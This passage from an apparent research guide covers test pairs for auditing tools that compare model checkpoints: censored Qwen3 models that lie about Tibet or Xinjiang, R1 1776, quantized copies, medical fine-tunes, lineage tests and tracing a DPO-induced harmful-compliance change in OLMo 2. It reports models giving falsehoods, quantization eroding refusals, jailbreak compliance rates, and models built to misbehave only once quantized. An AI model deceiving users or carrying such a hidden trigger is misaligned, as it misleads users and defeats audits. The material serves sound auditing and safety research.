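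Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Tibet, Falun Gong, Xinjiang and COVID. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and another model scored the answers for accuracy. False answers scored 0, refusals 50 and correct answers 100. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the final test. This scoring favored questions that produced falsehoods over questions that Qwen3 always refused. The researchers thought a test made of refusals would be too easy, because models with their refusals removed would score best on it.

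The list of true facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics and is about as capable as the Qwen3 models in the test. It answered every question 20 times. Other programs split the answers into single claims, merged duplicates and checked each claim. Only claims that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers stayed on the list, which left more than 1,500 facts. For instance, the list for the question about what led to the dissident Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008 includes the fact that he was one of the main drafters of the manifesto Charter 08.

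Casademunt and colleagues then tried to get truthful answers from Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Some methods changed only the prompt, by asking for honesty, starting the answer for the model, dropping the chat format so that the model continued a document, or including earlier exchanges with truthful answers. Others changed the model, through refusal removal, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, or steering, which shifts the activations toward truthfulness as the model writes. A judge compared each answer with the list of facts and gave it an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

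| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Request for honesty | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Answer started for the model | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| Text written in the user's turn | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
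| No chat format | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Truthful earlier exchanges | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Refusal removal | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

Nearly every method helped, but their ranking depended on the model. Truthful earlier exchanges worked best on the larger model but were mediocre on the smaller one, where honesty fine-tuning worked best. Refusal removal, the most interesting case for choosing pairs, almost eliminated refusals in both models. However, the share of the smaller model's answers that contained a falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%, perhaps simply because a model that refuses less makes more false statements.

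Casademunt and colleagues also pooled each model's ten answers to a question, as an auditor who can ask repeatedly would. The share of facts revealed by the smaller model's pooled answers rose from 26% with no intervention to 73% after honesty fine-tuning. The training examples were unrelated to the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the model's own knowledge. Two of the prompt-based methods, dropping the chat format and adding earlier exchanges, also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. The better of the two raised the share of facts revealed from 26–41% to 80–92%.

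Several methods failed. Having the model write part of the user's message had worked on models with planted secrets, but here it lowered the honesty score of both models. Adding random noise to the activations had so little effect that it was left out of the main results. Sparse autoencoders produced a few features that seemed informative, but most just reflected the words in the text. Asking the smaller model to be honest doubled its refusals, from 17.6% to 35.4%. No method eliminated all falsehoods.

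It is also unclear how far the successful methods worked by encouraging honesty. Adding earlier exchanges to the prompt improved the answers even when those exchanges were random chat, and so did fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some methods mainly impair the model's ability to hide information. Before crediting an honesty method, a tester should run the same procedure with neutral material and see how much of the gain remains.

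Detecting the falsehoods was easier than preventing them. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on truthful and untruthful answers, so guessing scores 50%. When Qwen3-32B judged its own answers as if another model had written them, it scored 86.3%, and the smaller model scored 83.2%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8% and 96.3% on the same two sets of answers. Asking the models to confess in a follow-up question worked less well, scoring 75.3% on the larger model and 34.4% on the smaller one, which confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, scored 71.3% on the larger model and 82.7% on the smaller one, and took less compute to run.

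Those figures make the results look somewhat better than they are, because the test left out answers that were hard to label as truthful or untruthful. GPT-4.1 mini, the reference model, also had an advantage because the list of facts came from its answers, so a true statement it never made earns no credit. Still, this is an unusually good answer key for a behavior that no researcher planted, and the questions, code and transcripts are public.

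The testbed suits tools for eliciting concealed knowledge and detecting lies. It is less useful for model diffing, because it supplies an answer key for one model at a time and Qwen3-32B has no public base model to compare it with. Testers also can't look up what the developers did to censor the model, because the developers haven't documented the censorship as a separate step. Censorship varies between model families. The online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports high honesty scores for the Chinese models GLM, MiMo and Kimi, although Kimi showed some signs of censorship.

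### R1 1776 as the other half of a pair

Auditors can compare a censored model with a version that someone has retrained to answer the questions it avoids. The best-known such version is R1 1776, which the search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek-R1. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model further on these prompts. The new model kept DeepSeek-R1's scores on reasoning benchmarks. This pair is unusual among public pairs because the change is narrow and clearly described, and a company made it in a model meant for use.

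In this pair, unlike in most audits, the later checkpoint is the more forthcoming one. This hardly matters for a diffing tool, which has to find that the two models differ on a few hundred political topics and agree on most other things. The tester can measure the size of the difference by asking both checkpoints the 90 questions from Casademunt and colleagues.

The "before" model has to be the one from which the fine-tuned model was trained. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which Casademunt and colleagues tested, can't be the ancestor of R1 1776 because it came out later. The tester should also run the downloaded weights, not DeepSeek's app. As *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains, the app adds filters on the company's servers that can interrupt or overwrite an answer. An auditor who compared the app with R1 1776 would therefore see the effects of the filters as well as those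 of training.

The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 is more practical for most research groups than the full-size models, which are too large for them to run, but it differs less from its ancestor. That ancestor is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Casademunt and colleagues considered it for their testbed but dropped it because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1. This may be because Llama didn't have R1's censorship to begin with.

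The precision at which weights are stored can also change what a model refuses. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 at its original precision with a copy quantized to 8 bits. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics that the original did not. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service was running the quantized version, so customers were using a more censored model than the one Perplexity had evaluated during development.

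## Choosing quantized copies and domain-tuned models

The 8-bit copy of R1 1776 is a surprising case because quantization is meant to save memory without changing what a model does, and nobody chooses which behaviors it will affect. A tester can use a quantized copy to see whether a tool reports differences that aren't there. Domain tuning is meant to change the model, so a domain-tuned model can show whether the tool finds a broad change with a known subject.

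### How quantization works

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space, but each weight can take only one of sixteen values. To fit these values more closely to the original weights, the quantization program splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale.

Suppose a block holds the weights 0.12, -0.53, 0.31 and 0.70, and its scale is 0.1. A 4-bit copy permits sixteen values, which are the whole numbers from -8 to 7 multiplied by the scale. The program stores the weights as 1, -5, 3 and 7, so the copy computes with 0.1, -0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. The largest error is 0.03. An 8-bit copy spreads 256 values over the same range, so they are about 0.006 apart and every error is below about 0.003.

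One large weight can make the other weights in its block less accurate. If the last weight were 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0, and both 0.12 and 0.31 would become zero. Quantization methods differ mainly in how they limit this error. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed-precision schemes, which keep the most sensitive parts of the network at about 6 bits and compress the rest further. Two other common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model and use the results to decide how to round.

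*Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that changing the language of the sample text used in quantization changed how well the resulting model worked in different languages, more so with GPTQ than with AWQ. "The 4-bit copy of Llama" could therefore refer to many different checkpoints, so a tester should record the method, the number of bits, the sample text and the software.

### Average scores and individual answers

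A model and its quantized copy can both score 75% on a test without getting the same questions right, as *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) points out. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured how often this happens. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 benchmark questions, then repeated the test with changes that should have made no difference and with several quantized versions. These are some of the results:

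| Version | Accuracy | Answers that flipped between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.43% | – |
| Original, run again | 42.45% | 1.3% |
| Original, on different hardware | 42.58% | 2.7% |
| 8-bit copy (FP8) | 42.48% | 8.7% |
| 4-bit copy | 40.70% | 12.6% |

Two runs with identical weights can give different answers because computers round numbers as they calculate and the order of the calculations can vary. The 8-bit copy changed about 2,200 answers, with roughly as many becoming right as wrong. With the 4-bit copy, about 1,800 answers became wrong and about 1,400 became right.

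Kübler and colleagues turn this into a test. Let *b* be the number of answers that went from right to wrong, *c* the number that went from wrong to right, and *N* the number of questions. Accuracy falls by (*b* − *c*)/*N*. If quantization did no net harm, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so *b* should look like the number of heads in *b* + *c* fair coin tosses. Because the test ignores questions on which the two versions agree, it can detect losses as small as 0.3 points.

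Dutta and colleagues proposed in 2024 treating the flip rate itself as a sign of damage, but Kübler and colleagues object that harmless changes also cause flips. An auditor needs the same caution, because anyone who looks for a theme in the 8-bit copy's changed answers will probably find one that isn't real.

Quantization can change token probabilities much more than it changes answers. Qamar and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the original and quantized models using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B on a test of physical common sense, the distance was 0.56, even though accuracy only fell from 68.9% to 68.7% and under 5% of answers flipped. So a pair that is nearly null for a tool that reads answers can be far from null for one that reads probabilities.

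Software faults can also look like quantization damage. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, against 57.2% for the original. The loss was much smaller when they checked the same copy in a different program, which pointed to a bug in the first serving program.

### Refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine quantized copies, measured text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, although those methods produced only 11 of the 51 versions. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose main quality score rose by eight points. Among the mixed-precision copies made with llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal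 computers, none at 4 bits or more changed the refusal rate by more than three points, according to the study's main judge.

Quantization doesn't always weaken refusals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training) at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so quantization did not make it safer in any useful sense. Qwen2.5 3B moved toward harmful output in a separate test of how easily its refusals could be bypassed, and Qwen3 4B showed no significant change.

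Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect by building six versions of each of the two models that had changed, with random errors as large as the 4-bit rounding errors. Refusal rose in some versions and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed refusal almost in proportion. Reversing their sign seemed to push it the other way, though neither reversed version differed significantly from its original. The effect therefore depends on the specific rounding errors in a given copy.

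This may help explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused about 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ copy of the same model complied with jailbreaks about five percentage points less often than the original. The two studies used different prompts, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they also used different copies. A tester writing an answer key can't take the refusal entry from a study of someone else's copy.

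The usual quality check, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, won't catch the problem either. When Kaya halved the rounding errors in Llama 3.2 3B, that measure barely changed, but the model's rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

### Less common languages and long reasoning

Most tests of quantized models are in English, where the losses tend to be smallest. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find facts hidden in very long texts in 26 languages. Accuracy changed little at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it fell by up to five times as much in other languages as in English. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) found a similar gap in small models at 3 bits, where the ability to predict text worsened two to four times as much outside English.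 *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) covered 55 language pairs and found that larger models mostly kept their translation quality, but some models entirely lost the ability to translate certain less common languages into English.

It is hard to predict which languages quantization will harm. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, gave a multiple-choice exam to small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models and their 4-bit copies. Gemma 4 E4B lost 11.4 points in Arabic, 4.3 in English and 3.9 in Hindi. Qwen 3.5 4B lost 7.0 points in Swahili, 2.7 in Arabic and none in English. Qwen's small loss in Hindi is uninformative because the original model scored 3.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

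The choice of model can matter more than the language. On the multilingual search task used by Mekala and colleagues, one 4-bit quantization method lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59% but slightly raised the score of Qwen2.5 72B, a model of about the same size.

Long reasoning has many steps at which rounding errors could cause a mistake, but moderate quantization does little harm. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found losses of at most 1% when only the weights were quantized to 4 bits. Lower precision does more harm, especially in small models. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition math. Quantizing it to 3 bits with AWQ lowered its score from 85.6% to 47.0% and made its reasoning 4.5 times as long.

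In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the copy had reached the right solution and then abandoned it. The original did this 19 times. The two versions differed most on words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and hardly at all on mathematical symbols. When Lotfi and colleagues made hesitation words less likely, the reasoning got shorter with little or no loss of accuracy. An answer key could list the copy's increased second-guessing as a specific, measurable change, and a tool that compares token probabilities should be able to find it.

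### Using a quantized copy as a null pair

A null pair has no difference of the kind an auditor is looking for, so any such difference the auditor reports is a false finding. A model and its 8-bit copy usually come close to being a null pair. In Kaya's study, the judge gave the 8-bit copies a different label on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates moved by about one point at most, and none of the shifts was significant. Such a pair is a more demanding check than running one model twice, because the auditor sees many differing answers, much as in a real audit, but with no pattern behind them. If a tool reports a new personality or political leaning in the copy, that finding is almost certainly false. The number of these false findings helps a tester interpret the tool's findings on pairs that really differ.

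Copies at 4 bits and below are better for testing whether a tool can detect small changes spread across the whole model. A tester can compare the original with its 8-, 4- and 3-bit copies to find where the tool first detects a change. Kaya's scaling method allows finer steps. The tester adds any multiple *a* of the 4-bit copy's rounding errors, *E*, to the original weights, *W*, which gives *W* + *aE*. Setting *a* to 0.5 halves the change, and setting it to 2 doubles it.

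Before using a copy as a null pair, the tester should measure the behaviors the audit is about. Some copies need to be ruled out or treated with suspicion:

- **Copies of models whose safety or political behavior came from recent fine-tuning.** R1 1776 showed that 8 bits can be enough to bring back refusals that training had removed.
- **Copies of models trained to forget a topic.** *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites earlier work in which quantization brought back up to 83% of the information that models had supposedly unlearned.
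- **Copies whose makers used quantization to repair something.** The method in *Q-realign* (2026), for example, restores a fine-tuned model's safety behavior during quantization.
- **Copies of models from an untrusted source.** Someone can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once quantized, as both Kaya and Kadadekar note. Making the copy oneself is no protection, because the fault lies in the original weights. The tester should start from the developer's official release.

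The last case would also make a good test, since the tool would have to find a deliberate change in what looks like a routine compression. But such a pair is a model organism, and its maker has to disclose what was changed so that the tool's findings can be checked.

### Domain-tuned releases and their parents

A domain-tuned model is useful for these tests only if its developer says which model it came from, and many developers do. Meta made the programming model Code Llama from Llama 2 in 2023, and Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder from Qwen2.5 a year later. The legal model SaulLM-7B started from Mistral 7B, and the finance model FinMA from the first LLaMA. Medicine is the best field to start with, because it has newer pairs and several groups have compared medical models with their base models under matched conditions.

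In the largest of these comparisons, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) tested ten medical language models, and two that also read images, against the models they were adapted from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted a win only when the difference was statistically significant. The table shows their results for five of the models on tests of medical knowledge, with three worked examples in each prompt.

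| Medical model | Parent | Added training data | Better / no clear difference / worse than parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Research articles | 46% / 54% / 0% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | Undisclosed | 31% / 69% / 0% |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B | Chat conversations, research articles, exam questions | 0% / 64% / 36% |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | Clinical guidelines, research articles | 0% / 23% / 77% |
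| BioMedGPT-LM 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Research articles | 0% / 8% / 92% |

The developers of these models had mostly reported improvements. Jeong and colleagues show how easily a comparison can produce that result. Without worked examples, the medical models beat their parents in 9.0% of cases. When the researchers tuned the prompt only for the medical model, gave the parent the same prompt and counted any difference as a win, the figure rose to 74.2%. Even when each model had its own best prompt, the two could be nearly the same. Apart from the worked examples, the best prompts for Clinical Camel and its parent on one exam had the same instruction and differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

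Clinical Camel also shows how skill in a topic can be confused with skill in a format. On questions about real clinical notes, it beat its parent in 87.5% of cases without worked examples, but in no cases with them. Its parent was a base model, and its added training included ordinary chat conversations, so much of its apparent skill with clinical notes was probably just skill at answering questions.

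Newer medical models do seem to have learned something from fine-tuning. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ranked 61 models by how often each beat the others on medical benchmarks. Google's MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 50.2%, compared with 46.1% for its parent, Gemma 3 27B, and the 4B version gained by a similar amount. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) held the prompt, settings and precision fixed and found that MedGemma 4B scored 6.8 points higher than Gemma 3 4B. Neither study tuned prompts for each model, so part of the gap could come from the prompts. But *Medmarks* mostly used prompts from the original benchmarks, which give the medical models no obvious advantage.

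Other pairs in *Medmarks* are harder to interpret. Baichuan-M2 beat its parent, but it is a reasoning model and the parent is not. Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its parent on questions with a fixed answer and clearly better on open-ended ones. The paper's text reports that AntAngelMed scored 3.5 points higher than its parent, but one table shows the two almost level.

The gain also depends on the task. In *MedMeta* (2026), models had to write the conclusion of a review of medical studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both relied on their training alone, but the two did not differ significantly when given the source material.

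Each of these results compares a model with its own parent, and only that comparison belongs in an answer key. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that MedGemma 4B and another medical model, BioMed-R1-8B, improved on their parents by 17% and 20%. Yet Qwen3 8B, which has no special medical training, had the best average score in the same test. A tester who compared MedGemma with Qwen3 might wrongly conclude that medical tuning hurts performance.

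### What the key for a domain-tuned pair can contain

The topic is the obvious first entry, but it is worth the least because an auditor who sees the name MedGemma or BioMistral can identify it without any tool. The tester should rename the files and remove their descriptions, but a few questions on different subjects may still reveal the topic, and narrow training can leave traces of its subject in the activations even on unrelated text. Naming the topic should be a minimum requirement, and most of the credit should go to findings about what changed within it.

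Tuning a model on a domain can worsen its understanding of that domain's vocabulary. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, did worse than its parent on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about such terms. This pair is a good entry because an auditor who guessed from the topic would expect the opposite.

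Domain tuning can also change answer style. Warner and colleagues noticed that medically tuned models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions and give correct answers in an unexpected form. Small models in general did this too, so the tester should check whether the tuned model does it more than its parent. A tester who doesn't allow for formatting errors may record a loss of medical knowledge when only the formatting got worse.

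Fine-tuning for a specialized use can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. This is the most important change to record for safety, and developers rarely advertise it. *Q-realign* aims to repair this problem. To find out whether it occurred in a given medical or legal model, the tester should run the same harmful and harmless requests on both checkpoints. If refusals fell, the pair offers a realistic test of whether a tool can find an unintended side effect that a larger, obvious and intended change could obscure.

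The table compares the two kinds of pair.

| | Quantized copy | Domain-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | Very small at 8 bits; varies widely at 4 bits; often large at 3 bits and below | Modest on medical exams, sometimes negative; can be larger in style and format |
| Breadth | Spread over the whole model, with uneven effects on refusals, languages and long reasoning | Centered on one field, with possible side effects elsewhere |
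| Documentation | Method and number of bits usually known; sample text often not; behavioral effects need measuring for each copy | Parent and topic usually known; training data sometimes undisclosed; side effects rarely reported |
| Likely use | Counting false findings (8 bits); testing sensitivity to faint changes (4 bits and below) | Testing whether a tool finds specific changes and side effects beyond the topic |

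## Establishing what really changed between two checkpoints

A model card may name the wrong parent or describe a change that nobody else can reproduce. The tester should find this out before running any auditing tool, because anyone who has already seen a tool's findings will be tempted to look hardest for evidence that supports them. The procedure has six steps:

1. Confirm that the later checkpoint descends from the earlier one.
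2. List every change that the model cards, reports and datasets suggest.
3. Measure each suspected change in both checkpoints, and drop those that don't replicate.
4. Trace the remaining changes to the training data, if the data are open.
5. Retrain without the suspected data to confirm the cause.
6. Freeze the list.

Steps 4 and 5 are practical only for fully open models such as Olmo. The key is still usable without these steps, but it can't show where a behavior came from.

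### Confirming descent

Hugging Face has a field in which uploaders can name the model they started from, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on the site, of which 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% listed any training datasets. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that about 60% of more than 800,000 models had no model card or an uninformative one. Even the informative cards often named the model at the root of the family tree instead of the direct parent. A tester who relies on such a card will mistake several rounds of training for one.

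Researchers also misidentify parent models. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) developed a measure of the distance between two models' weights and tested it on a published benchmark of related models. One supposed parent and child were as far apart as unrelated models. The benchmark's documentation listed Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model, but that model's own card names a different parent.

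*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) graded the evidence for 22 parent-child links, giving an A to structured metadata and a B to an official statement in prose. That order seems wrong for uploads by third parties, who can put anything in the metadata. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) followed a safer rule in *modelDNA*. They took the true parents for their benchmark from the developers' own reports, release notes and model cards, because the metadata field was what they wanted to audit.

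Comparing weights is a way to check whether one model was derived from another without relying on anyone's word. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only slightly. If *a* and *b* are the two models' weights, each written as one long list of numbers, their cosine similarity is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate it from a sample of a few hundred megabytes, which avoids downloading the whole model. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Their full tool, which adds three other measures, picked the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and accepted none of 107 wrong pairings. However, the test included few models, and the tool mistook one very light fine-tune for a quantized copy.

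Other similarity scores are harder to interpret without scores from unrelated models for comparison. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, which range from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Models from the same series need particular care because they can match closely even when neither is a fine-tune of the other. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found this with the weight statistics of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which differ in size.

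*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The units within a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. If two models began from separate random weights, unit 17 in one has no special relation to unit 17 in the other, and a shuffled copy of the first model should match the second about as well as the unshuffled version. If one model descends from the other, the original order matches far better. When the unshuffled version matches the second model better than all of 99 shuffled copies do, the p-value is 1/100. A faster variant pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions.

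The faster test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models, even though one of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after its parent. It also correctly treated as unrelated two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Comparing outputs worked less well. Code Llama is derived from Llama 2, but two unrelated models had next-token probabilities closer to Llama 2's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by testing whether the suspected parent resembles the child more than unrelated control models do. This is useful when the weights are secret, which they aren't for a public pair.

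These tests show that two models are related but not which was fine-tuned from the other, and two fine-tunes of the same base model will pass them as easily as a parent and child. Release dates and documentation usually show which model is the parent. For cases where they don't, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes another method. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it inherit the increase. If one of two related models shows all of the other's increases plus one more, it is probably the child. When the researchers had the training examples, their method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with 17% or less for guessing.

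A lineage check also can't show how much the behavior changed. On Ritch's measure, 4-bit quantization, which rounds the weights, moved a small model by 0.258. That is nearly as large as the distance between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, which works out to about 0.29.

### Listing the claimed changes and measuring them

The tester now writes down every difference the documents suggest, in a form that a measurement could refute. For example, "better at coding" becomes "solves more problems on this benchmark with these settings." If the datasets are open, the tester should also list any topic or style that is unusually common in them.

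A topic in the training data is only a candidate for what changed in the model. *Watch the Weights* classified 3,000 examples sampled from OLMo's SFT and DPO data and found political content in 1.7% to 3.7% of them, but its method found no matching change in the weights. Math made up 4.8% to 7.7% of the examples, but the model solved only 8.5% of the problems on a standard math test. Neither result is conclusive, since the method could have missed a political change and a low math score may still be an improvement. Still, they suggest that an answer key shouldn't simply list the topics in the dataset.

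The tester then needs to measure each candidate difference on both checkpoints, with the same prompts, several answers per prompt and the same judge. If the tester tries 40 candidates at the usual 5% significance level, about two will pass by chance even if nothing changed. So it's worth repeating the measurement on fresh prompts and keeping only the differences that show up again.

Pairs that start from a base model have a further problem, which is that the base model may score low on a behavior simply because it wanders off and never answers. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran into this with Olmo 3 7B. They picked seven behaviors that seemed to appear when the base model went through SFT:

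- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Rosser and Lee then checked whether the differences were real. The base model gave a usable assistant-style answer only 14.5% of the time. When they started its reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only the usable answers, the gap between the models shrank for all seven behaviors and vanished for some. A reasonable gap remained for formatting, validating feelings and refusal, so these are the safest of the seven to put in a key.

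### Tracing a change to its data: OLMo 2 7B

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) is the best worked example of the remaining steps. Xiao and Aranguri compared the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and found that when harmful requests came with an instruction about how to write the answer, such as a length limit, the DPO model complied with some that the SFT model refused. Without that instruction, both models refused.

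To measure the change, Xiao and Aranguri took 120 requests of this kind from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They sampled 100 answers to each from both checkpoints, with and without the writing instruction, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether the answers were harmful. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply from SFT to DPO, but only with the instruction present. The increase also appeared on a separate set of more natural prompts, and was even larger in the 32-billion-parameter model. This evidence already makes the change a solid entry by the standard of step 3.

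Xiao and Aranguri then looked for which of the 378,000 preference pairs in the DPO data had caused the behavior. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that only the DPO model answered harmfully, and only when the instruction was present. For each of the 150, they ran both models' answers through the SFT model and averaged its activations over each answer. They subtracted the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's, then averaged the 150 differences to get a single vector *v* for the behavior.

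They treated the training data the same way. For each preference pair *i*, they subtracted the average activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred answer to get a vector *d*ᵢ. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between *v* and *d*ᵢ. A high score means that the preferred answer differs from the rejected one in the same way that the DPO model's harmful answers differ from the SFT model's refusals. The top-ranked pairs contained requests for crude or explicit material, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused.

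A ranking like this is only a correlation, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the data, repeated the DPO training from the SFT checkpoint, and compared each resulting model with one retrained on the unchanged data.

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on math score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | None noticeable |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Small drop |
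| Drop every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change |

The last row shows the largest reduction, which came from dropping four of the language models used to build the dataset. The developers had collected answers from 20 models, had GPT-4o grade them, and marked the best-graded answer as preferred. Xiao and Aranguri chose the four by looking for models whose preferred answers turned up most often near the top of the ranking. Dropping them is much less targeted than removing the 30,000 pairs. If the 20 models had contributed equally, it would remove over a third of the dataset, compared with 8% for the pairs. Different ranking methods also picked out different sets of four models.

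Xiao and Aranguri compared their vector with two other ways of ranking the pairs, a language-model judge and a method based on training gradients. The other two methods did better when removing only a few pairs, but the vector did best when removing 30,000. The vector cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

### Why retraining makes a stronger key than a model card

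A model card describes what the developer meant to change and what they happened to measure, and this behavior was neither. Even if the developer had noticed it, they could only have reported in the card that it appeared after DPO, not whether the preference data, the training settings or something else caused it.

Retraining holds the starting checkpoint, the method and most of the data fixed, so a large fall in the behavior has few explanations other than the changed data. Xiao and Aranguri also removed random pairs, which rules out the smaller amount of data alone as the explanation. The swap is stronger evidence than the removal because it keeps the prompts and answers and reverses only which answer the training favors. More than a third of the harmful behavior survived the removal of the 30,000 pairs, so the key can list them as a major cause but not the only one.

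Retraining also gives the tester a new checkpoint, which allows a comparison that no model card can provide. A tool that really detects this behavior should find it when comparing the SFT and DPO models, and much less of it when comparing the SFT model with the retrained one.

This kind of work requires the training recipe as well as the data. Leon Bergen, a researcher at Goodfire, told Ai2 that the whole Olmo pipeline can be reproduced, so the team could change one component and measure the effect against the official checkpoints. If a developer publishes a dataset but not the recipe, step 4 is possible but step 5 is mostly guesswork.

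### Behaviors that filtering doesn't remove

Rosser and Lee found that not every behavior can be traced this way, though they had expected otherwise. To keep costs down, they left the original weights of the Olmo 3 7B base model unchanged and trained a small add-on with 25,000 documents, about 1% of the SFT data. They ranked the documents by their likely contribution to each of the seven behaviors, using a language-model judge, a probe, activation differences and a gradient-based method. Then they removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of documents at random.

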